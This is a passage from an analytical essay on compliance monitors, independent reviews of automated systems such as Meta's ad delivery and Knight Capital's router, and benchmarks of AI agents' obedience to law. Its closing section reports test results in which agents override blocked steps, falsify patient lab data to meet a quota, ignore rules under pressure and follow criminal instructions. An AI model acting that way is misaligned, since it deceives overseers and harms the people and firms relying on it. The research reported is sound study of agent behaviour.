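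These results are only marginally significant, and 56% is a surprisingly large effect for an outsider's review of compliance controls. Companies that commit serious offenses may also lose customers, executives and research money, with or without a monitor. The study is a reason to look for hidden harms of monitorships, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

### Whether the monitors caused the drop

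Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. In the study, companies that reported their own offense were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. Companies with more independent directors were also less likely to get one. Companies that made larger payments, which usually go with worse offenses, were more likely to get one.

Prosecutors also tended to demand other reforms from the companies that got monitors, requiring board changes at 78% of them but only 40% of the others. When the researchers adjusted for board changes, the drop in violations during the agreement shrank to about 18% and was only marginally significant. Some of the apparent benefit of monitors may therefore come from these other reforms.

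Required changes to accounting and financial controls had a more lasting association with fewer violations. In the analysis of all companies, those required to make such changes had about 26% fewer violations both during and after the agreement. Prosecutors didn't assign these changes at random either, so the comparison has the same weakness. Still, it suggests that a permanent change to a company's systems may have a longer effect than an outsider's attention.

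In one matched comparison, which sorts companies into similar groups, those that later got monitors already had about 17% fewer violations between the end of the offense and the agreement, before any monitor arrived. This difference is only marginally significant, and it doesn't appear in the full sample or the weighted comparison. But if it is real, it accounts for much of the 25% reduction that the same comparison shows during the monitorship. Companies may start to improve when investigators arrive.

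Gallo and colleagues give two good reasons why selection is less likely to explain their whole result, though neither rules it out. Whether a company gets a monitor depends partly on which administration is in office and which prosecutors handle the case, and these have little to do with the company. The researchers also calculated that unmeasured differences between companies with and without monitors would have to matter at least twice as much as all the measured differences together to explain away the result.

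Homer (2020), in *Examining corporate blameworthiness in relation to federal organizational sentencing*, studied a different group, organizations that federal courts sentenced between 2011 and 2018. Of the nine measures of blameworthiness she tested, such as a history of misconduct or obstruction of justice, only one predicted whether a court ordered monitoring. Courts were more likely to order it for organizations that existed mainly to commit crimes. This could mean that courts impose monitors somewhat haphazardly, which would make it easier for researchers to compare organizations with and without monitors. But courts may instead be responding to facts missing from the sentencing data, which could bias that comparison.

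Penalties could also fall because regulators look less closely at a company that already has a monitor, even if its employees behave as before. Gallo and colleagues tested this by counting inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant difference between monitored and unmonitored companies.

This check leaves open the possibility that fewer inspections explain part of the drop in environmental penalties. Among companies that the agency ever inspected, the estimate was −0.265, or about 23% fewer inspections at monitored companies, which is almost exactly the size of the drop in violations. The estimate falls slightly short of statistical significance (t = −1.6). The researchers had no similar data on workplace inspections, which matter more because employment violations are the largest category.

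### What the violations were, and when they happened

Employment violations, such as unpaid wages and unsafe workplaces, make up 37% of the total. Environmental violations make up another 25%, and foreign bribery only 2%. The study counts a small safety fine and a major bribery case as one violation each.

This makes it harder to use the study to judge certificates. Almost half the monitors were appointed because of foreign bribery, so their certificates would not have covered the conduct behind workplace fines at their companies.

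To show that one type of violation wasn't driving the result, the researchers reran the analysis without violations of the same type as the original offense. The results barely changed, which also means that most of the drop occurred in areas the monitors were not there to examine. An anti-bribery monitor might indirectly reduce safety violations by strengthening the hotline or making managers more cautious. But it is at least as plausible that the drop had another cause, such as less attention from regulators.

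A more serious doubt arises because Violation Tracker doesn't give the year of the misconduct, as Shirley (2023) points out in *Crime and Punishment*. Using prosecutions and accounting cases, she estimates that punishment comes two to four years after misconduct ends, and she dates each violation two years before the case closed. Gallo and colleagues don't describe a similar adjustment, so they presumably counted violations in the year of the penalty.

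Suppose a company has a monitor from January 2012 to December 2014, and penalties follow misconduct by two years. Penalties in 2012 and 2013 would then be for misconduct in 2010 and 2011, before the monitor arrived, and penalties in 2015 and 2016 would be for misconduct in 2013 and 2014. A drop in penalties during the monitorship would partly reflect improvements made before it began, and a rise afterward that looked like a return to old habits would reflect misconduct that happened under the monitor.

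The lag is probably shorter for most of the violations in the study. A safety inspector can cite a factory within months, while a bribery investigation takes years. The problem is therefore worst for bribery and fraud, the offenses monitors usually deal with. Researchers could test how much the lag matters by repeating the study using the dates of the misconduct, at least for the larger cases.

### Rival and later studies

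Shirley's study is the closest to a rival, but it addresses a different question. Using a sample of 212 criminal settlements with listed US companies, she compares companies that signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements with those that pleaded guilty. Companies that signed agreements were later less likely to face another federal prosecution or an accounting case from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

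She regards the increase in regulatory violations as confirming that violations rise once monitors leave. The increase is only weak evidence for this, because her comparison doesn't separate companies with monitors from those without, and most agreements don't require a monitor. Her study is more useful for showing how much the findings depend on the choice of outcome, since the same companies look reformed when judged by new prosecutions but not by regulatory penalties.

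Shirley also summarizes a 2022 study by Files and colleagues, which found that monitored companies paid lower audit fees and that their financial reports gained credibility. This shows that auditors and investors value a monitor's presence, but audit fees can't show whether they are right to do so.

No replication of the 2023 study is known as of late 2026, though one may exist. In February 2026, Root Martinez wrote on CLS Blue Sky Blog that the empirical research was still limited and that the effects of monitorships often fade once they end. Much of the evidence comes from a single sample of 59 monitorships, so it would be safer to say that the effects may fade.

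If violations did return to earlier levels, that wouldn't prove the certificates wrong, because they don't guarantee future compliance. But prosecutors and investors who read a certificate mainly want to know what the company will do next. If the benefit depends on the monitor's presence, it begins to disappear just as the monitor issues the certificate.

### Why a certificate that nearly every company gets predicts little

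Gallo and colleagues compare monitored companies with unmonitored ones. Learning what the certificate itself adds would require comparing certified companies with monitored companies that weren't certified. Monitors seem to rarely refuse final certification, although nobody publishes the rate. If refusals are rare, that limits how much anyone can learn from a certificate, even if monitors have excellent judgment.

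For example, suppose 100 companies have monitors and 30 later reoffend. The monitors certify 95 of the companies and refuse to certify the other five, four of which reoffend.

| | Reoffend | Don't reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 26 | 69 | 95 |
| Refused | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| All monitored companies | 30 | 70 | 100 |

These monitors are usually right to refuse certification, since 80% of the companies they refuse go on to reoffend. A refusal should make people much more worried about a company. But 26 of the 95 certified companies (27%) also reoffend. The rate for all monitored companies is 30%, so learning that a company was certified should lower an investor's estimate of its risk by less than three percentage points.

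Better judgment would hardly help if monitors still refused only five companies, because they would certify most of the companies that will reoffend. Even if all five refused companies reoffended, so would 25 of the 95 certified companies, or 26%.

To lower the reoffending rate among certified companies to about 10%, the monitors would have to refuse about 29 companies and still be right about 80% of them. They would then have refused about 23 of the 30 reoffenders, leaving seven among the 71 certified companies. Prosecutors would have to prosecute nearly a third of all monitored companies or extend their monitorships, which they show little sign of wanting to do.

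Monitorships can be useful even if nearly every company passes. Monitors keep making recommendations until a company meets the standard, and the threat of refusal may persuade managers to finish the work, as it perhaps did at Odebrecht. If every company improved greatly before certification, nearly all would deserve to pass, and the overall rate of reoffending would be low. That benefit would come from the monitorship, and the certificate would still do little to distinguish one monitored company from another.

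A yes-or-no certificate also leaves out information the monitor has. The length of any extension, the number of failed tests and the time the final controls had been running would probably predict later violations better than the certificate does.

### Data that would measure the certificate's value

Researchers would need a record of every monitorship, including those that ended early. Each record should include the monitor's test results and show whether the monitor certified the program, refused to, or never reached a decision. If there was a certificate, the record should give its date and scope. Since monitors' reports are mostly confidential, the Justice Department might have to give researchers access on condition that they don't identify companies.

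The record of later violations should cover at least five years after the monitor leaves, because bribery and fraud take a long time to surface. It should date each violation by when the misconduct occurred and separate violations within the certificate's scope from all others. Researchers would also need to know how often regulators inspected each company, so that they don't mistake a lack of inspections for good behavior.

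There would still be too few cases for a comparison. By early 2025, only about 32 of the monitorships on the Fraud Section's list had ended or were close to ending. If monitors refused to certify 5% of companies, that would yield one or two refusals. Getting twenty would take about 400 monitorships. According to Mondaq's *Building trust from day one*, the section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, though Tonolli counted none for 2025. Even at five a year, 400 monitorships would take eighty years.

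Combining records from several agencies and countries would help, though their standards differ. The companies that the department released ahead of schedule in 2025 offer another comparison, since some left without a certificate. But officials may have released companies that were doing well or had lobbied hard, so any difference in their later records would be difficult to interpret.

Retesting would produce results much sooner than waiting for violations would. Two years after certification, the government could choose a random sample of certified companies and have an outsider repeat the monitor's main tests. At the invented manufacturer with corrupt sales agents, the outsider would draw another sample of payments and check whether staff still verified who owned each agency. If the controls worked at certification but failed two years later, the program has decayed. Prosecutors would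 have to write the retest into the settlement, because the company would otherwise have no duty to allow it.

When they sign, monitors could also estimate the probability that the company will commit another violation of the same kind within five years. If about 10% of the companies they rated at 10% reoffended, and about 40% of those they rated at 40%, prosecutors would have good reason to trust their judgment. Monitors might resist giving such an estimate for a client, and a company would certainly object to a published estimate of 40%, so the estimates would probably have to stay confidential until researchers could publish them as a group.

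## Independent reviews of automated decision systems

Software can record each decision it makes, so an outside reviewer can count results that a company's monitor has to estimate from samples and interviews. The reviewer can also run the same case through a system twice, with a control on and then off. A monitor can't run that test on a sales department. These advantages should make it easier to vouch for software than for a company.

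In practice, reviewers have found automated decision systems difficult to assess. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to keep imbalances in who saw its housing ads within set numerical limits. Upstart, an online lender, let a law firm look for fairer versions of its credit model. At Knight Capital, a stockbroker, the chief executive vouched for the controls on its automated trading a few months before a software fault cost the firm more than $460 million.

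### How Meta's system adjusts the audience for housing ads

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement with the complaint. The department alleged that Meta violated the Fair Housing Act by using software that relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System."

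Housing ads can reach a lopsided audience even if the advertiser aims them at everyone. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain that Meta holds an auction among advertisers each time it can show a user an ad. Meta multiplies each ad's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click or take another action the advertiser wants, then adds a score for the ad's quality. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an apartment ad, the ad will tend to win more of the auctions to reach men.

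Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the new system compares them with the "eligible audience," meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. It then raises or lowers the ad's bids to make the two audiences more similar.

The settlement calls the gap between them the "variance." Suppose men and women should each receive half the showings of an ad, but men receive 40% and women 60%:

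½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to close the gap. The calculation for race uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Users who see more ads count for more in the baseline. If women are half the eligible users but see 55% of all ads, their target share of the showings is 55%.

Users report their own sex, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using census statistics.

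The settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets. They gave the judge their figures in a January 2023 letter, the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). The targets rose in three steps. For example, among ads shown more than 1,000 times, the share with a variance by sex of 10% or less had to reach 82.6% by April 2023, 87.2% by August and 91.7% by December.

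This is an outcome standard, so Meta can choose its method and nobody has to judge the company's policies or training. It also allows a fair amount of imbalance, since even under the final targets 19% of those ads could exceed the 10% limit for race.

### What Guidehouse verified

The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid and the department approved. The settlement required a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness and excluded anyone who had already worked for either side on the matter. Meta reported its results every four months, and Guidehouse had to verify them or explain why it could not.

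Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers ads that finished running between May and August 2024. The table gives the share of ads within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Target, ads with at least 300 showings | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
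| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, and Guidehouse got the same percentages when it repeated the calculations. Guidehouse also tested how Meta produced the numbers. It had no records of individual users, so it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads and had Meta run its sampling process on this data. The samples looked random, as they should.

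In the real data, Guidehouse found that for 1.67% of ads, the number of showings differed by more than 20% depending on whether Meta counted them by sex or by race. Meta explained that it leaves out users whose sex or race it can't determine. Guidehouse then treated all ads with doubtful data as failures, and Meta still met every target. For instance, the share within the 10% limit for race fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%.

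The checks were careful, but Guidehouse relied on Meta for the underlying counts. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it could do little to confirm the counts independently. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement restricts this kind of reliance. The housing settlement let Guidehouse ask for more information and sent access disputes to the court, but Guidehouse's task was only to verify the agreed numbers.

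The figures for race are also less certain than they appear. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold Meta used to estimate race. It accepted Meta's 50% threshold because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

If Meta had missed a target, at first it would only have had to explain the failure and propose a remedy. After two misses in a row, either side could have started a dispute process that might end in court. The government had already released Meta when the system launched in January 2023, nearly six months before the first review. A monitor's refusal to certify a company under a deferred prosecution agreement is more threatening, because the criminal charge is still pending.

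### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues ran the independent test that Guidehouse had not run. They placed pairs of identical ads and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta's system would adjust its audience. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours. The ads were actually for products such as golf, hair care and college courses, because Meta might have rejected unlabeled housing ads. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex.

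They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex. Without the system, all 18 ads in the race tests had a variance above 10%. With it, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. Variance was much lower in the sex tests, where 15 of 18 ads were below 5% even without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, which weakens the test. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads the system had adjusted, which assumes that the system's target was correct. But ads with quite different natural audiences ended up with similar actual audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

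On average, the adjusted ads reached 9.82% fewer people, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the system made the audience more balanced but reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, which researchers call "leveling down." The settlement's targets permit this because they cover only each group's share of the showings.

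They also count showings instead of people. If Meta shows an apartment ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the showings. If the baseline is also evenly split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad.

A third gap comes from counting every ad equally, whether it has a thousand showings or a million. Using data on nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings unadjusted. There's no evidence that Meta did this, and Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, because ads with more than 1,000 showings did better than the full group. But those figures don't separate out the very largest ads.

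In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide from the advocacy group Upturn for lawyers, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system covers only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act also protects people on grounds such as religion, disability and family status. No court decided that a variance below 10% is lawful. Guidehouse could therefore verify that Meta had kept its agreement, but not that Meta's housing ads complied with the act.

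Meta later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, which its civil rights chief announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The settlement's targets did not apply to those ads, and the system seems to have changed their audiences much less. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as housing, Black users made up about 43–44% of its audience. They made up 55–60% when the label was employment or credit, and 60–65% with no label. This was a single ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that a reviewer's approval of the system for housing ads is little evidence of how well it works for other ads.

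Higher costs may also be avoidable. When the researchers divided an ad's budget between demographic groups in advance, the ad reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system, and at a lower cost.

The settlement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced how it ended. The department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. The page dates from January 2025, before the next report was due, so it doesn't show whether the reviews continued. The settlement required no final certification, so the term could have simply expired. After that date, the settlement no longer required Meta to keep the system running unless the parties agreed otherwise.

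### Upstart and the model it didn't adopt

Upstart uses machine learning to decide who gets a consumer loan and at what price, drawing on unusual data such as applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, warned that using education could disadvantage Black and other minority borrowers. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a fair lending monitor, and the firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. The agreement was private, so no prosecutor oversaw it who could extend the monitorship or file charges.

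The monitor and two firms of technical specialists examined whether any of the model's variables were proxies for race or another protected characteristic. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate if it uses a variable that closely tracks race. Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence of close proxies.

It also found that Black applicants had lower approval rates. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended that effect. A lender can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. But as Relman Colfax reads the law, the lender must switch to a less discriminatory alternative if one would reasonably meet the same need.

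The monitor, Relman Colfax, therefore looked for a different model that would predict repayment about as well with smaller disparities. By September 2022 it had found one that it thought would probably have been viable. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company run the same search on its current model and on future versions. This was sensible, because lenders can replace a model faster than a monitor can study it, and approval of the old version would have had little value.

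Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center, but it rejected the proposed alternative model because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. It proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities. The monitor did not validate that claim. The company also told National Mortgage News that lower approval rates for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem caused by decades of inequality, including in credit scores.

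The final report left the parties at an impasse over how to decide whether two models perform comparably. The monitor wanted to allow for the uncertainty in how well any model will perform. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a lender expects 500 defaults on 10,000 loans but knows the true number could easily fall between 470 and 530. An alternative model would approve more Black applicants, with 510 expected defaults, which is within that range.

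One could call the models comparable, because 510 is well within the range the lender already accepts. But the lender could reply that it still expects ten more defaults, which would cost $80,000 at $8,000 each, and that such losses would accumulate if it accepted a small one at every update.

Both arguments have some merit. The monitor's approach seems closer to a rule that requires an alternative to meet business needs "reasonably," since almost any alternative would fail if the slightest loss of accuracy ruled it out. But the range alone isn't enough to decide the question. A lender with little data would have a wide range, so it would have to accept a larger expected loss simply because it knew less about its model.

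Better testing of Upstart's own alternative might have narrowed the dispute but couldn't have ended it, because the parties disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must give up, which is a legal question. The monitor could measure both models and recommend one, but it had no power to decide that question.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires stockbrokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. This is a process standard, much like the one in a monitor's certificate. The rule also requires some specific controls, including ones that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls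 comply, but the rule does not require anyone outside the firm to confirm this.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American stocks. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure to a function called Power Peg in the software that sent orders to exchanges. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out a series of smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer had all the shares. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

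In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

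The program began on August 1. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after customers had their shares. The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

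Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. As a result, incoming orders switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

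After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold short $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### The certificate Knight's chief executive signed

The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, more than a year before the failure. Knight had controls earlier in an order's path, but no adequate ones at the last point before orders reached the market. Even comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault.

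Without hindsight, few reviewers would have picked out a forgotten function from 2003 as the main danger. But the rule required brokers to block orders beyond a preset financial limit, and a reviewer who had never heard of Power Peg could still have discovered that Knight's main risk tool could only report trades after they had happened.

Knight's own reviews were too narrow to catch it. The first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using invented data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Despite this warning, Knight fixed that particular problem without conducting a wider review.

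In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. The SEC called the certificate defective because it should have stated that Knight's controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake that the chief executive hadn't noticed.

With the correct wording, the certificate would have been false, and the loss probably would still have happened. The chief executive believed the controls complied, as did the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements. Personal liability gives executives a reason to ask questions, but here everyone who signed relied on the same incomplete reviews. An outside reviewer who started from Knight's list of controls might have made the same mistake. A more useful test would have been to simulate a router that wouldn't stop sending orders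 and see whether anything blocked it.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and trading controls, but this review came only after the loss.

### A number, a comparison and a process

| System | Who vouched for it | Type of test | What the review found | What it missed or left open |
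|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's housing ads | Guidehouse, every four months | Numerical outcome standard | Meta met the agreed targets | Number of people reached, cost, other protected groups |
| Upstart's credit model | No final approval; Relman Colfax reported findings | Comparison with alternative models | Lower approval rates for Black applicants and a probable alternative | Whether the law required a switch |
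| Knight's order router | Chief executive, yearly | Process standard | No serious fault before August 2012 | Missing limits and checks |

Meta's test was the easiest to apply because anyone with the data could calculate whether the company had passed. It was this clear because the formula left out the hardest questions. The parties had to choose what to count before the system launched, and Guidehouse had no authority to change the formula when outsiders pointed out its omissions.

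An outcome standard would also have worked badly at Knight. If the SEC had allowed one faulty order per million over the previous year, Knight's router might well have passed on the morning of August 1, because Power Peg had not yet started sending orders. Past results are a good guide to frequent failures, but not to rare and very expensive ones. Assessing the risk of those requires someone to examine the controls, though Knight's case shows how easily reviewers can do that badly.

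A process standard would probably have done little to correct the lopsided audiences for housing ads. Meta could have trained its engineers, written policies and held regular reviews while its auctions went on producing those audiences. It made sense to measure the imbalance, since that was possible.

Comparing models helps when nobody can say what result would be acceptable. No published figure specifies how large a gap in approval rates a lender may have, for example, but a monitor can still show that a better model seems to be available. Someone needs the authority to decide how much better the alternative must be and how much the company must give up to adopt it, and nobody in Upstart's monitorship had that authority.

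### How far these systems resemble AI agents

An AI agent shares some features that made these systems hard to vouch for. It can repeat a mistake thousands of times before a person notices, as Knight's router did. Its developer can replace the underlying model during a review, as Upstart did, and the new version may behave differently.

Meta's, Upstart's and Knight's systems each did one task, whereas a general agent may send emails, sign contracts, move money and write software. Knight's router could do harm only by sending orders, so a limit on orders just before they reached the market would have contained almost any fault, even an unforeseen one. A company can put a similar limit on an agent's payments, but that won't stop the agent from making a false promise to a customer.

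Violations by an agent are also harder to count. The Justice Department and Meta could agree on a ratio because the case concerned how the software distributed ads among groups. An agent that buys supplies might raise issues under sanctions, privacy and competition law in one afternoon, and whether a payment is a commission or a bribe depends on facts outside the payment record. Someone has to judge each action in context, which is expensive, so reviewers would soon return to sampling.

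Agents also choose their own steps toward a goal. Knight's router followed faulty instructions, but if a control had stopped it, it could not have looked for another way to trade. An agent might get around a control that had worked in every test, as sales staff sometimes do. In this respect, reviewing an agent is more like reviewing a workforce than checking Meta's ad figures.

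## What tests of AI agents can show about obedience to law

A researcher can put an AI agent through the same situation hundreds of times, then change one detail and run it again. Since 2025 several groups have used this method to measure how often agents break laws or rules while doing ordinary office work. Most of the agents broke them often, but the rates ranged from zero to about 90%, depending on the model and on small details such as where the agent read the rule.

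A company can cite a test with no violations as evidence that its agent obeys the law, but an agent that handles millions of tasks could still commit many violations. The test is weaker evidence if the agent can tell it apart from real work.

### European law and American copyright

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as agents at simulated organizations in the European Union. The researchers wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600 by rewording. The requests covered data protection, discrimination, consumer protection, competition, copyright and scientific misconduct. None asked for anything illegal, but the agent could carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully. They compared the agent's commands with a scoring guide based on EU legislation.

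The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3% of trials, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions made little difference.

These rates may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers discarded any trial in which the agent didn't use the necessary tool, and in the category with the most discards they kept only about 30% of trials. In many of the discarded trials, the agent had probably misunderstood the request. But the researchers would also have discarded any trial in which the agent held back because the action looked illegal.

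*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked 11 models to choose a photograph for a web page, a piece of merchandise or a slide deck. Half of the 200 photographs were in the public domain and half were copyrighted stock images that looked much the same. An agent could tell them apart by reading the information attached to each file. Choosing a copyrighted photograph counted as a violation.

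When the request didn't mention copyright, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose a copyrighted photograph about 38% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so about 50% of the time, the same rate as picking at random. A reminder to respect copyright cut these rates to about 11% and 25%.

The researchers also gave the tasks to 176 people. Without a reminder, people did about as badly as the better agents (36%). With one, they almost stopped choosing copyrighted photographs, which no agent managed. When the request said not to worry about licenses, violations rose among people and among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but fell for every proprietary model, perhaps because the word "licenses" prompted a check.

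In about 45% of the violations the researchers examined, the agent never opened the file information. In some others, it read the copyright notice and reasoned that the user must already have bought the rights because the photograph was in the project folder. That might be true in a real office, but the test treats it as false, so it measures obedience to copyright law under assumptions a court would have to check.

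*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists choices that developers must make before an AI system can follow the law, including which country's law applies, which areas of law matter and how to interpret the rules. A tester has to make the same choices. The paper also notes that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. Copyright is convenient to test because a person can infringe it without meaning to. Bribery and fraud, which monitors usually deal with, depend much more on what somebody knew and intended.

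### Company rules, quotas and fines

Other tests put an agent's goal in conflict with a company rule or an ethical limit. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks that an agent can't fully complete without breaking a rule. For example, finishing a task may mean making a payment that still lacks a second signature, or deleting mailboxes that the company must keep for a lawsuit. To obey the rule, the agent has to leave the task unfinished and report back.

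The twelve open models broke a rule in 4.7% of runs on average when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document. The researchers then told the agents to keep going until the task was done and sent automatic reminders whenever they stopped. Violations rose to 8.5% for rules in the request and 43.6% for rules in documents. Under this pressure, the rates for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, to 89.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

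In 98.3% of these violations of document rules, the rule's text had appeared in the agent's results before the agent first used a work tool. The most common way around a blocked step was an emergency option, much like the "urgent" button at the invented manufacturer. One agent noted that the option was only for payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models numerical targets that were hard to reach honestly. In one of the 40 scenarios, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One agent overwrote the lab results of the other 25 patients in the database so that they would qualify too. Across all scenarios, the violation rate ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok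 4.20.

Most of the models could recognize their own violations. When Grok 4.20 later judged its own runs, it rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical. Better training on the rules would therefore probably not be enough to prevent violations.

Threatening an AI agent with a fine can make it less likely to obey the law. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation. Ten always chose a certified supplier when the instructions said the law required one and mentioned no penalty. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

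The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so disobeying would have cost no more than obeying, even if a fine were certain. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine.

Overall compliance in their experiment ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. These figures need careful interpretation because the researchers counted choosing an uncertified supplier as noncompliance even under the version of the instructions that made certification optional.

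All these tests use requests that look innocent. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examines the cruder problem of whether an agent will help with a crime when instructed to. It reports that 12 of 16 models told to protect a company's profits followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The other four, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, resisted.

### How the researchers judged a violation

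| Test | Models | Violation rate | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues | 7 | 45–62% | Compared commands with a guide based on EU law |
| Hui and colleagues | 11 | 38–50% with no mention of copyright | Checked the copyright status of the chosen photograph |
| Okamoto and colleagues | 12 | 10.5–56.5% | Checked whether the supplier had a certificate |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 | 1–90% for document rules, under pressure to finish | Used code to check whether the agent changed a protected item |
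| Li and colleagues | 12 | 0–63% | Took the median score of a panel of AI judges |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because some tasks tempt the agent more strongly than others. The scoring methods also differ. Scoring by code gives the same answer every time but catches only the violations its programmers anticipated. An AI judge can notice unexpected violations, but it can also be wrong. In Li and colleagues' test, at least three of the four AI judges agreed on whether a run was a violation 96.5% of the time. But no human checked the scores, and judges with similar training could make the same mistakes.

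Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors can be unreliable too. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain planted shortcuts, and software can detect when an agent takes one. This works well for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find others.

### Cheating on a task is not the same as breaking the law

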